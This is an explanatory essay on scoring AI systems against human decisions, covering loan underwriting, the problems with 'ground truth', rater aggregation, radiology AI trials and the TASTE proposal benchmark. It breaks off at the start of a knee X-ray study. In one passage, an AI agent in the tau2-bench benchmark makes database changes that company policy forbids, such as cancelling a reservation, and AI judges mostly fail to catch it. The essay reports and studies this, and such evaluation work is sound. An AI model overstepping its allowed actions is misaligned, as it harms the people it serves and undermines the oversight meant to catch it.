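# Human Decisions as the Reference Standard for Evaluating AI

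## What it means to score an AI system against human decisions

Evaluating an AI system requires comparing its output with something else, very often a record of what people did. Researchers compare a program's reading of a chest scan with radiologists' readings, a driving system's planned path with the path a human driver took, and a coding system's patch with the patch a project's maintainers accepted. A closer match gets a higher score. This method assumes that the people were right, or close enough to right that matching them is good. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on what the evaluator wants to find out.

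### One loan file, three questions

For example, a bank has bought an AI system that reads loan applications, and the bank wants to know how good the system is. The bank has a file of ten years of applications. Each row lists one applicant's income, debts, credit history and requested amount, the loan officer's decision to approve or deny, and, where the bank made the loan, whether the borrower repaid it.

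The *human record* is the stored set of the officers' decisions. A row's *label* is the answer attached to it, here "approve" or "deny". Repayment is an *outcome*, something that happened after the decision, regardless of what the officer expected.

Suppose the bank wants the system to predict what its officers would decide, perhaps to plan their workload. Each recorded decision is then correct by definition, unless it was mistyped. An officer who refused a creditworthy applicant because of a headache still refused, and a system that predicted approval was wrong about that case.

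Suppose instead that the bank wants to know who will repay. The officer's decision is now a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of the one the bank cares about. Officers try to approve people who will repay, so their decisions should correlate with repayment, but how strongly is an empirical question. When the system disagrees with an officer, the system may be right. The bank could score the system on repayment itself, but it has no repayment history for applicants the officers turned away, a problem known as *selective labels*.

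The bank or its regulator may instead want to know who *ought* to get a loan. Neither column of the file is enough to settle that. Repayment is relevant, but so is how much risk a bank should carry for first-time buyers, and whether a loan was a good one if the borrower skipped meals to repay it. The officer's decision is one opinion, from someone who has experience but also works for the bank. Some past lending opinions in the United States were appalling. In the 1930s the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that rated communities of color as high risk, and other federal agencies continued the discrimination into the 1950s. A system that matched 99 of every 100 lending decisions from 1950 would be excellent at predicting what the officer decided, but that agreement would count against it as a guide to who ought to get a loan.

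All three cases use the same rows and the same arithmetic, and differ only in what the score means. This makes it easy to mistake one for another, even when nobody lies. A vendor might measure how well its system predicts loan officers' decisions, a buyer might take the figure as a measure of credit risk, and a newspaper might then report that the system makes good lending decisions.

The slide is easiest with an *exemplar*, a recorded decision or piece of work used as a model of how to do the task. A bank that gives a trainee or an AI system an old loan memo and asks for more like it has already formed a view of how the work should be done.

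### Agreement, and agreement beyond luck

The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which two sources give the same answer. Say the officer and the AI each approve 90 of the same 100 applications, and they agree on 84. Those figures fix everything else:

| | Officer approves | Officer denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| AI denies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
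| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The AI agreed with 84% of the officer's decisions, but it identified only two of the ten people the officer turned down.

Two raters who approve nine applications in ten will agree most of the time even if they draw their decisions from a hat. Both approve with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both deny with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and so chance alone produces agreement of 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

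kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. A one-line script that approves everybody agrees with the officer on 90 applications, which is a higher agreement rate than the AI's. But the script's chance agreement is also 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa depends heavily on the approval rates. If the officer and the AI had each approved 50 of the 100 and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. An agreement rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the approval rates. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so an AI with a kappa of 1 would make every bad decision the officer made.

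### A real loan file

Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, ran nearly this comparison. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) describes almost 1,000 loans, originated in 1993 and 1994, that Freddie Mac bought as part of an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had assessed the loans by hand. Freddie Mac's staff later put the same loans through an emulation of the 1995 version of its software, Loan Prospector, and followed them to mid-2001 to see which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind. Each loan thus had an outcome and two ratings of "accept" or "caution", one from the underwriters and one from the software.

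| Software | Underwriters | Share of loans | Delinquency (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| accept | caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| caution | caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| caution | accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

The software and the underwriters agreed on 51.7% of the loans. They would have agreed on 49.8% by chance, so kappa is about 0.04, and the software was barely better than random guessing at predicting underwriters' decisions.

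In this sample, the software predicted delinquency much better than the underwriters did. Loans the software accepted became delinquent at a fifth of the average rate, whether the underwriters had accepted or flagged them. Loans the underwriters accepted became delinquent at 1.03 times the average rate, and loans they flagged at 0.96 times, so their ratings carried almost no information about which borrowers would fall behind. The 2000 version of the software agreed with the underwriters even less (50.4%, with a kappa just below zero), and the loans it flagged became delinquent at 2.5 to 3.5 times the average rate.

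These results call for caution because the three researchers worked for the company whose software performed better, and affordable housing loans may not resemble ordinary ones. The sample also included only loans that lenders had made, so the comparison leaves out applicants they refused. Underwriters might do better in other settings. But the results still show that predicting an underwriter's decision is different from predicting repayment, and an evaluator who had only the agreement rate would have rejected the software.

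The American mortgage industry tried both targets. Early versions of Fannie Mae's system automated the company's existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's system used new rules drawn from statistics. Around two-thirds of US mortgage originations in 2023 went through one of the two systems, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

Who ought to get a loan is a separate question. Gates and colleagues report critics' complaint that software built on historical data simply codifies social inequities. They reply partly by pointing to access. On the same pool of 2002 applications, the 1995 software would have accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version would have accepted 83%. This evidence is relevant, but a critic who thinks the 2002 version would reject the wrong 17% has no reason to be persuaded by it.

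### People as the answer key, people as the competitor

That study used the underwriters' ratings in two ways. The agreement rate treated them as the correct answers and scored the software against them. The delinquency comparison scored both the underwriters and the software against the borrowers' payments, and the underwriters did worse.

When human decisions are the answer key, people score 100% by construction, and an AI system can at best match them. Any case in which the system improves on their decisions counts as a mistake. An evaluator who wants to show that a system is *better* than loan officers therefore cannot use the officers' decisions as the key. The evaluator needs a key from another source and must score both the officers and the system against it. The officers' score is then the *human baseline*, which the system can exceed.

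Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between human-like and human-level AI in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A human-level system does as well as people on a task, while a human-like one shows similar answers, doubts and mistakes. A program that solved mathematics problems correctly by methods no person would use would be human-level but not human-like. They argue that people's responses are the right answer key for questions with no independent standard of correctness, such as whether a joke is funny. In theorem proving or protein structure prediction, reproducing human errors may do harm.

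The researchers also checked whether some existing answer keys match people's judgments. They took nine benchmarks, mostly of social and moral judgment, each with a single official answer per item, and gave a pool of 117 participants 30 items from each. On average, participants matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about supportive language, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One item was the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A little of the shortfall may come from converting participants' slider ratings into matches and mismatches. Still, if the benchmark is meant to test for human-like judgment, the mismatches more likely reflect errors in the key than poor judgment by the participants.

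In some studies, people serve in neither role. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six language models and 100 people the same tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment, and measured how perceived risk affected action. The models' risk attitudes fell in a narrower range than the people's. This result describes a difference, and showing that the human range is preferable would require a separate argument.

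### "Ground truth"

Evaluators usually call the answers they treat as correct the *ground truth*. The phrase came into AI from remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. An aircraft photographs a field, and somebody walks out to the field to check what is there. *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces the phrase to American military reconnaissance. It appears in intelligence documents from early 1964, one of which explains it in a footnote, and in a civilian conference volume from 1965, but Woodhouse could not find the first use.

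This works well for crops. A field is either wheat or it isn't, and a person standing in it is the best available judge. Woodhouse thinks the term "ground truth" is legitimate only for clear-cut categories like this, and gives albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects, as a case where it misleads. On the Greenland ice, weather stations measure albedo from a height of 2.8 meters and cover at most 346 square meters, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. When a research team flew a drone over the area in between, they found the stations overstated the albedo of the wider surface by up to 10%. Scientists had frequently attributed such discrepancies to the satellite because they treated the station as the "ground truth".

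When an AI system is scored against a loan officer's decisions, every disagreement counts as the AI's error, even when the loan officer was wrong.

Medicine uses a more modest term, *reference standard*, for the source of answers against which evaluators score a test. It can be a biopsy or a panel of radiologists, and it only has to be the best method available, whereas a "gold standard", strictly, would be free of error. Medical journals have traditionally required researchers to describe their reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends that practice to AI with a minimum list of what a study must report. Remote sensing has been less strict. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) observes that users of reference data in that field typically assume it is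 perfect, and that this assumption is rarely valid.

### Every answer key involves choices

The deeper criticism of "ground truth" is that people make it rather than find it. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, reports on two years inside a European image-processing laboratory, where researchers usually relied on human-marked images both to design an algorithm and to test it. The usual workflow had five steps: collect images, have people mark the targets in them, assemble images and marks into a database, design the algorithm on one part of the database, and test it on the rest.

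The laboratory worked on saliency detection, which means finding the part of a picture that catches the eye. For years the field had no reference answers to score programs against, because different people look at different places. In 2007 another team created a set by collecting 130,099 images and keeping the 20,840 that, in their view, contained a single salient object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team dropped every image on which the rectangles overlapped by less than 80%. That left around 13,000, from which they drew 5,000 at random for nine more people to mark. This gave the field a usable reference, but it changed the question from what catches the eye to which single object does, and the team had removed the images people would have disagreed about before any program was scored.

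The researchers Jaton followed wanted programs that could handle cluttered scenes and faces, so they built their own answer key from 800 images, 632 of them with faces. Their algorithm beat all its rivals on this key, but reviewers rejected the paper in 2014 because the team hadn't tested on any other dataset. According to Jaton, the rivals would have won on the older datasets because their designers had built them for the problem those datasets posed.

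Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that every ground truth is the product of human decisions and could have come out differently. In one of their examples, a model that sorted Martian terrain into 14 types reached 74% accuracy. Its makers regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained again, and got 92%. Which figure is right depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need all 14 distinctions. Another example is a mushroom dataset that researchers have used for decades to test programs that separate edible from poisonous mushrooms. Its compilers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and did not preserve which they were. That grouping is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it means that some answers of "edible" are counted as wrong without evidence that the mushroom is poisonous.

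Defining an outcome also involves choices. Freddie Mac's researchers had to choose payments 90 days late as the outcome, rather than 30 days late or foreclosure, and a date to stop tracking the loans.

Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, and answer that different steps would have given a different dataset. That is true of the dataset, but whether a mushroom poisons the person who eats it does not depend on anyone's labeling scheme. Labels based on toxicology would be better than labels based on a compiler's caution. People make every ground truth, but they can make some closer to the facts than others. Högberg and colleagues themselves want researchers to build several ground truths for a problem and compare the results, and Jaton accepts that one can judge ground truths by their method, their selection of data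 and their statistical rigor.

Which reference is better depends on the question. Payment history is a far better reference than the officer's decision for assessing credit risk, but it is the wrong one for predicting what the officer will decide.

### Why use human records at all

AI systems are scored against human decisions mostly because those decisions already exist. By 2003 Loan Prospector was processing 40,000 applications a day, and a lender accumulates decisions like these whether or not anyone plans to use them for evaluation. Making an answer key from scratch is slower. Högberg and colleagues describe experienced neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices so that engineers would have a reference to score against.

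Records of decisions also reflect expertise that nobody has written down. An officer with twenty years at the same branch may notice that the details of an application are inconsistent without being able to give a rule for spotting it. The decision still goes into the file, and a system that matches such decisions on new cases has probably learned some of what the officer knows, but only some, because the file doesn't show how the officer reached the decision. A study of medical AI that Högberg and colleagues cite described this limitation as having the "know-what" of clinical practice without the know-how.

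Sometimes there is no other reference. Researchers contested the accuracy of a benchmark for personalized cancer immunotherapy, but it stayed in use because it was the only one that worked for the task. A better reference could still be found for that task, since tumors either respond to treatment or don't, but not for saliency or humor, where the question is how people react. Who ought to get a loan is harder to classify. No later event will settle it as a missed payment settles a prediction. Yet most people would say that the loan officers of 1950 were wrong, which they could not say if the officers' decisions were the only standard.

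## How human decisions become an answer key

A loan officer approves an application to settle that case, not to provide a reference answer for evaluating AI. Before an AI system can be scored against that approval, someone has to choose whose decisions count, record them, reduce each one to a label, combine the labels where several people judged the same case, filter out cases that look unusable, and publish the rest. Each step loses information, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell what was lost.

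### From a decision to a label

Evaluators usually choose people by their credentials and availability. The bank could use the decisions of all its officers, of those with ten years in the job, or of the one officer whose loans did best. Each choice would produce a different answer key, and the same AI system would score differently against each one.

When a loan officer decides on an application, the bank's software records only the information it has fields for. It records the applicant's income but not the phone call in which the applicant mentioned a new job starting on Monday. If that call decided the outcome, a system that reads only the file can match the officer's decision only by luck, and a mismatch counted as an error reflects missing information rather than bad judgment.

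Reducing the decision to a label loses more information. A loan officer may approve a smaller sum, ask for a co-signer, or tell the applicant to come back in three months. If the label has only two values, someone has to classify each of these decisions as "approve" or "deny", and that person may be a programmer who never met the officer.

One remedy is to ask several narrow questions instead of one broad one. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) did this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im ran 2,160 episodes, and two annotators independently labeled 120 of them on three points: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

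In one episode, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. An AI judge that read the transcript passed the episode, but the benchmark's own scoring failed it because the final database did not match the stored correct version.

The annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, and the AI judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup. A judge built on a stronger model still passed six. When given the policy document, that stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule also caught all 11 by checking only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened. However, the rule took the first of those facts from the benchmark's answer key, which a real airline wouldn't have, and 11 episodes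 is a small sample. But if the annotators had given each episode only a pass or fail, forbidden changes would have been grouped with every other kind of failure, and Im would have had a much harder time discovering that the judge missed them. The judge's consistency didn't reveal the problem. When it scored the same episode twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

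### Four kinds of record

How much a record loses depends a good deal on how it came about.

| Record | Information the person had | Options rejected | Reasons | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions logged during ordinary work | Only what the software stores | Rarely kept | A code or a short note | Real, but seldom recorded |
| Labels commissioned for a test | Known, because the evaluator supplied it | Only those on the form | Kept if the form asks | Set by the evaluator |
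| Step-by-step demonstrations | Partly visible in what the person looked up | Those the person tried and undid | Missing unless the person talks aloud | Partly visible in the timing |
| Finished work | Mostly missing | Mostly missing | Those the author chose to give | Missing |

Logged decisions have real stakes. A loan officer, for example, knows that the bank loses money on a bad loan. But the log seldom shows whether the officer spent an hour or four minutes on a file, and an answer key built from the log gives both decisions equal weight.

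With commissioned labels, the evaluator knows exactly what each rater saw and can ask how confident they were. But raters have only the information the evaluator gives them, and nothing happens if they get a case wrong. Both the hospital and the research benchmark discussed below had these problems.

A demonstration records the steps a person took as well as the result. For example, it might record a driver's steering and braking from second to second, or every command a programmer types. It includes false starts and corrections, which the other records mostly lack. But it doesn't show what the person was thinking, so a driver who saw a pedestrian and judged that the pedestrian would wait leaves the same record as a driver who saw nobody.

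Finished work, such as a merged code change or a published paper, contains only the choices people kept. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) used the published work of a leading political scientist as its reference. The newest AI models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. A paper probably records the design more fully than the choice of question. It describes the method at length but rarely lists the questions the researcher considered and dropped, so a model usually sees only the chosen question.

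### Combining several people's answers

When several people label the same case, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their answers into one. Evaluators often average numerical answers, such as estimates of a child's bone age, while the simplest rule for categories is a majority vote.

Suppose three radiologists, A, B and C, each read the same 1,000 chest scans and say whether there is a nodule, a small lump that may be cancer. Half of the scans have one. A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. Each radiologist misses nodules as often as they see nodules that aren't there, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer is right when all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324) or when exactly two are (0.216 + 0.216 + 0.036 = 0.468). These add up to 0.792, so the majority answer is right on 792 scans, compared with 900 for A alone.

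*Adjudication* settles disagreements through discussion or by referring them to another expert. In this example, the three radiologists disagree on 660 scans, and a fourth reader would have to settle all of them. The three agree on the other 340 scans but are all wrong on 16 of them. Even an excellent fourth reader would not correct those 16 errors, because adjudication covers only the scans on which the radiologists disagree.

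An evaluator who knew that A was the best reader could give A more weight, but usually nobody knows this in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each rater's error rates and the likely true answers together, using only the raters' answers.

This sounds impossible, but the pattern of agreement contains the necessary information. A and B agree on 58% of the scans, A and C also agree on 58%, and B and C agree on 52%. B and C each agree with A more often than they agree with each other, which suggests that A is closer to the truth. To put numbers on it, define a rater's *edge* as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. Two raters who err independently, and equally in both directions, agree at a rate of

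agreement = (1 + edge of one × edge of the other) / 2

The agreement rates therefore give A's edge times B's as 0.16, A's times C's as 0.16, and B's times C's as 0.04. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's edge, which is 0.64. A's edge is then 0.8, and B and C each have an edge of 0.2. Converted back, those are accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, recovered without a single known answer. (The arithmetic would also fit three raters who are usually wrong, so the evaluator has to assume that they do better than chance.)

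When A reports a nodule on a scan and B and C do not, the odds of a nodule start at 1 to 1, because half of the scans have nodules. A's answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. B's and C's answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The resulting odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance of a nodule, whereas the majority vote is for no nodule. With these numbers, the model's answer always matches A's, so it gets 900 scans right.

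Real raters are less tidy. One may miss many nodules and almost never invent one, so the full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer. Software fits it in a loop:

1. Start with provisional answers, usually from a majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true, and count how often each rater gave each response to each true answer.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case. An answer's probability is proportional to how common that answer is overall, multiplied by each rater's chance of responding as they did if that answer were true.
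4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The model's weak point is its assumption that raters err independently. Suppose C copies B. A still agrees with each of them on 58% of scans, but B and C now agree on 100%. The same arithmetic then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, even though A is the best reader of the three. Radiologists who trained under the same teacher can cause a milder version of this error if they tend to make the same mistakes. The model also assumes that every case has one true answer, which is reasonable for finding nodules but much less so for judging jokes.

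### Five AI tools in one hospital

In 2019 the radiology department of a large American hospital was considering five AI tools. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 of the department's managers, most of them also practicing radiologists, for 11 months as they assessed the tools (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021).

Every tool came with a high score. For four of them, this was an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the tool rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The brain tumor tool had a comparable score for how well its outlines overlapped with experts'. The department then ran its own trials with its own answer keys.

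| Tool | Reported score | Developers' key | Hospital's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | An expert's outline, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand x-rays | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Consensus of two |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One radiologist |
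| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

None of the tools met expectations. One manager said that a brain tumor outline they had projected onto a screen took "half the scalp with it". The managers first looked for faults in the tools, then began to doubt the answer keys. Hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so the bone age tool might have learned a different standard from the one the department taught. In the mammogram tool's study, the human readers worked without patients' earlier images so that they and the software would have the same input. Radiologists consider it malpractice to read mammograms that way in clinical work.

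Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between know-what and know-how. A label records a radiologist's conclusion. In ordinary work, the radiologist reaches it by comparing old images, reading the patient's history, calling a colleague, or ordering another scan when the first is unclear. A person labeling data for a test often can't do any of this but still has to give an answer. The managers also realized they knew little about how accurate their own department was. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one of them said of bone age readings.

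The argument about know-how is convincing, but the trials don't show that the tools were bad. For both breast cancer tools, the developers' answer key was better than the hospital's. Radiologists in the United States miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram, according to research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite. A tool that spotted one of those cancers would have been marked correct against a biopsy but wrong against the judgment of a radiologist who had missed it. One manager said that the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others.

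Accuracy scores had little influence on which tools the department pursued. It went ahead with three, including the chest tool, which only changed the order of the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. For that tool's trial, the managers had relabeled enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which makes sense for deciding who needs attention first but would be a mistake in a diagnosis. They kept the bone age and brain tumor tools because they thought the department's existing methods were poor enough that even a flawed tool might help. The department remained unsure about the two breast cancer tools, the only ones whose developers had checked them against biopsies.

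### A full example: TASTE

No test can confirm that a research proposal is good the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can tell good AI safety proposals from weak ones, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. The paper documents this work unusually well, so readers can follow every step in making the key.

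The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each proposal. The team added its own questions and ended up with 45. For each question, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and AI graders, with some human guidance, cut these to three. The selection favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones, so earlier human work shaped the test before any researcher scored anything. The team judged that favoring these proposals raised quality and reduced novelty.

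Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then judged the 135 proposals. Four researchers took each question. They scored its three proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had about six minutes per proposal. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

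To test the labels, Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the pair that researcher had not talked to. Before the discussions, the figure was 53%, where chance would give 50%. The team reports that it rose to 68% with two changes that are best considered separately, discussion and a filter for strong confidence.

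| | All preferences | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It seems to have helped among confident researchers, and it produced higher agreement than averaging the two partners' original scores, which gave 57%. But the two figures for strong confidence are based on only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the nine-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

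The recorded discussions suggest which disagreements talking can resolve. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A partner can clear up either in a minute. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about how some technique or future AI system would behave, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An hour's conversation is less likely to change those views.

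The team then kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

For many of these pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the labeler's discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, with the other seven tied. A more conventional measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement on 50 pairs. The 77% also depends on which pairs were randomly removed to meet the ten-appearance limit. Other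 random choices gave between 70% and 82%.

### What the filter removed

The team had good reason to filter. In an earlier exercise, researchers had compared human-written proposals with AI-written ones without discussions or confidence ratings. They preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. The result could have meant that the proposals were equally good, or that the judgments were too inconsistent to show a difference.

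Still, the filtered test is easier than the real job. Someone who runs a research program can reject the hopeless proposals quickly and will spend most of the time on close calls, which the two-point gap removes from the test. TASTE also includes few outstanding proposals, so it mostly measures whether a model can tell a weak proposal from a decent one. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores in the full dataset were 5s, and only two of the 50 proposals in the benchmark had a 5 from the researcher who labeled them.

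Filtering by confidence also changed whose taste the benchmark records. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. Those two may have been the best judges or just the most confident. The other researchers mostly agreed with the labels. The majority sided with the label on 63 pairs and against it on 16, and on those 16 a model that agrees with most of the researchers is marked wrong.

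Sharing the data can make up for some of this. The team gives AI safety researchers the 92 pairs and the underlying feedback on request, so those who disagree with the filter can build a different one. If the team had released only the final labels, other researchers could not have recovered the hesitations and changes of mind.

### How models scored on TASTE

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually match between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did slightly better than guessing, and the other models' results can't be distinguished from guessing.

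In the standard test, Baig and colleagues told each model to set its own taste aside and predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. This corresponds to predicting the officer's decision in the loan example. When they instead asked each model which proposal it thought was stronger, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, above Fable 5's 60%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. On a test this small, changing the question can change how the models rank.

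A model that knows nothing should get about half the pairs right, so ignorance alone doesn't explain scores below 50%. A model may score lower because it consistently applies a standard the researchers didn't use. Researchers and models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals answered it well enough, but the models often judged on that basis anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and 31% on pairs from the same question. When the team hid the question, its score on the same-question pairs rose to 47%. Only 18 pairs came from the same question, but most other models showed the same weakness. The models also tended to prefer whichever proposal they rated as more important, while the researchers' choices followed novelty more closely. Bad luck could also explain a low score, since guessing on 92 pairs gives a result under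 45% about one time in six.

Models look very different when they are scored on results instead of on agreement with human preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a fixed coding agent then ran. The score depended on how well the solution worked and how much computing the experiments used. Twenty-four human experts competed on the same problems. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict the TASTE scores, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But a model that runs better experiments than the experts might also have sound reasons to disagree with them about which proposal to pursue, and TASTE would count every such disagreement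 as a mistake.

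## What errors in the human record do to an AI's score

Errors in the human record distort an AI system's score by an amount that depends partly on how often the people were wrong, but more on whether the system was wrong about the same cases.

### Why a perfect system can score 85%

Take a yes/no question that has a correct answer, such as whether a chest scan shows a nodule. Let *a* be the share of cases where the AI is correct, *h* the share where the human record is correct, and *c* the share where both are correct.

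The AI and the record agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. At least one of them is right in a + h − c of the cases (adding a and h counts the shared successes twice, so c comes off once), and both are wrong in the remaining 1 − a − h + c. Adding the two kinds of agreement gives

agreement = c + (1 − a − h + c) = 1 − a − h + 2c

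If the AI's errors are independent of the record's, c is a × h, and the formula becomes

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose the record is right 85% of the time. On 100 cases, three different systems would do as follows:

| System | True accuracy | Both right | Only AI right | Only record right | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 80.75 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 81.5% |
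| Shared errors | 88% | 84 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 95% |

The least accurate system gets the highest score because it repeats 11 of the record's 15 errors, and each repeated error is scored as correct. The system that is right 95% of the time gets the lowest score, although it is right in 14.25 of the 18.5 cases scored as its mistakes.

A more accurate system still tends to score higher when the human record contains errors, if those errors are independent of the system's. When the record is correct 85% of the time (h = 0.85), a system with accuracy a scores 0.15 + 0.7a on average, so a system that is 10 points more accurate scores 7 points higher. The smaller gap makes similar systems harder to tell apart. A less accurate system can score higher on average only if it shares more of the record's errors.

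An evaluator who knows h but not c can still put bounds on the AI's accuracy, which can't differ from the record's by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. A system that scores 95% against this record is therefore between 80% and 90% accurate, and must be wrong at least a tenth of the time because it agrees with the record so often. A system that scores 81.5% could have any accuracy from 66.5% to 96.5%.

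### How far errors overlap in practice

The 88% system is an extreme case, as its *error consistency* shows. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses this measure to compare image-recognition networks with people. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each party was right or wrong on each case. For the 88% system, independent errors would give an agreement of 0.766, so its error consistency is (0.95 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or about 0.79. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests vision models on unfamiliar kinds of images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

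Less overlap can still distort the ranking. With an error consistency of 0.45, the 88% system would score 87.1%, above the perfect system's 85%. With 0.15, it would score 80.1% and correctly rank below the 95% system. But an evaluator needs the correct answers to calculate error consistency, and those are missing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the measure can't be high for two parties whose accuracies are far apart, so a low value may reflect a difference in skill.

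Evidence from real benchmarks is mixed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a popular benchmark for AI agents that turn questions into database queries, then rescored 16 agents. Their scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and their ranking changed considerably. On average, an agent gained credit for 16.4 examples that the old answer key had wrongly marked as failures, but lost credit for 8.0 on which it had matched a faulty answer.

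*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of AI-written code, reports the opposite result. Corrupting up to about 15% of the labels reversed very few rankings, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. The two results are compatible if, as seems likely, the artificial errors didn't tend to match any one model's mistakes. The database benchmark, by contrast, contained real human mistakes that some agents were apparently more prone to make too.

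### Fifty knees and two answer keys

Errors in the answer key can also distort a study of whether AI helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI assistant, four weeks apart. Some students started with the assistant and others without it. The assistant was deliberately mediocre and matched only 70% of the original labels.

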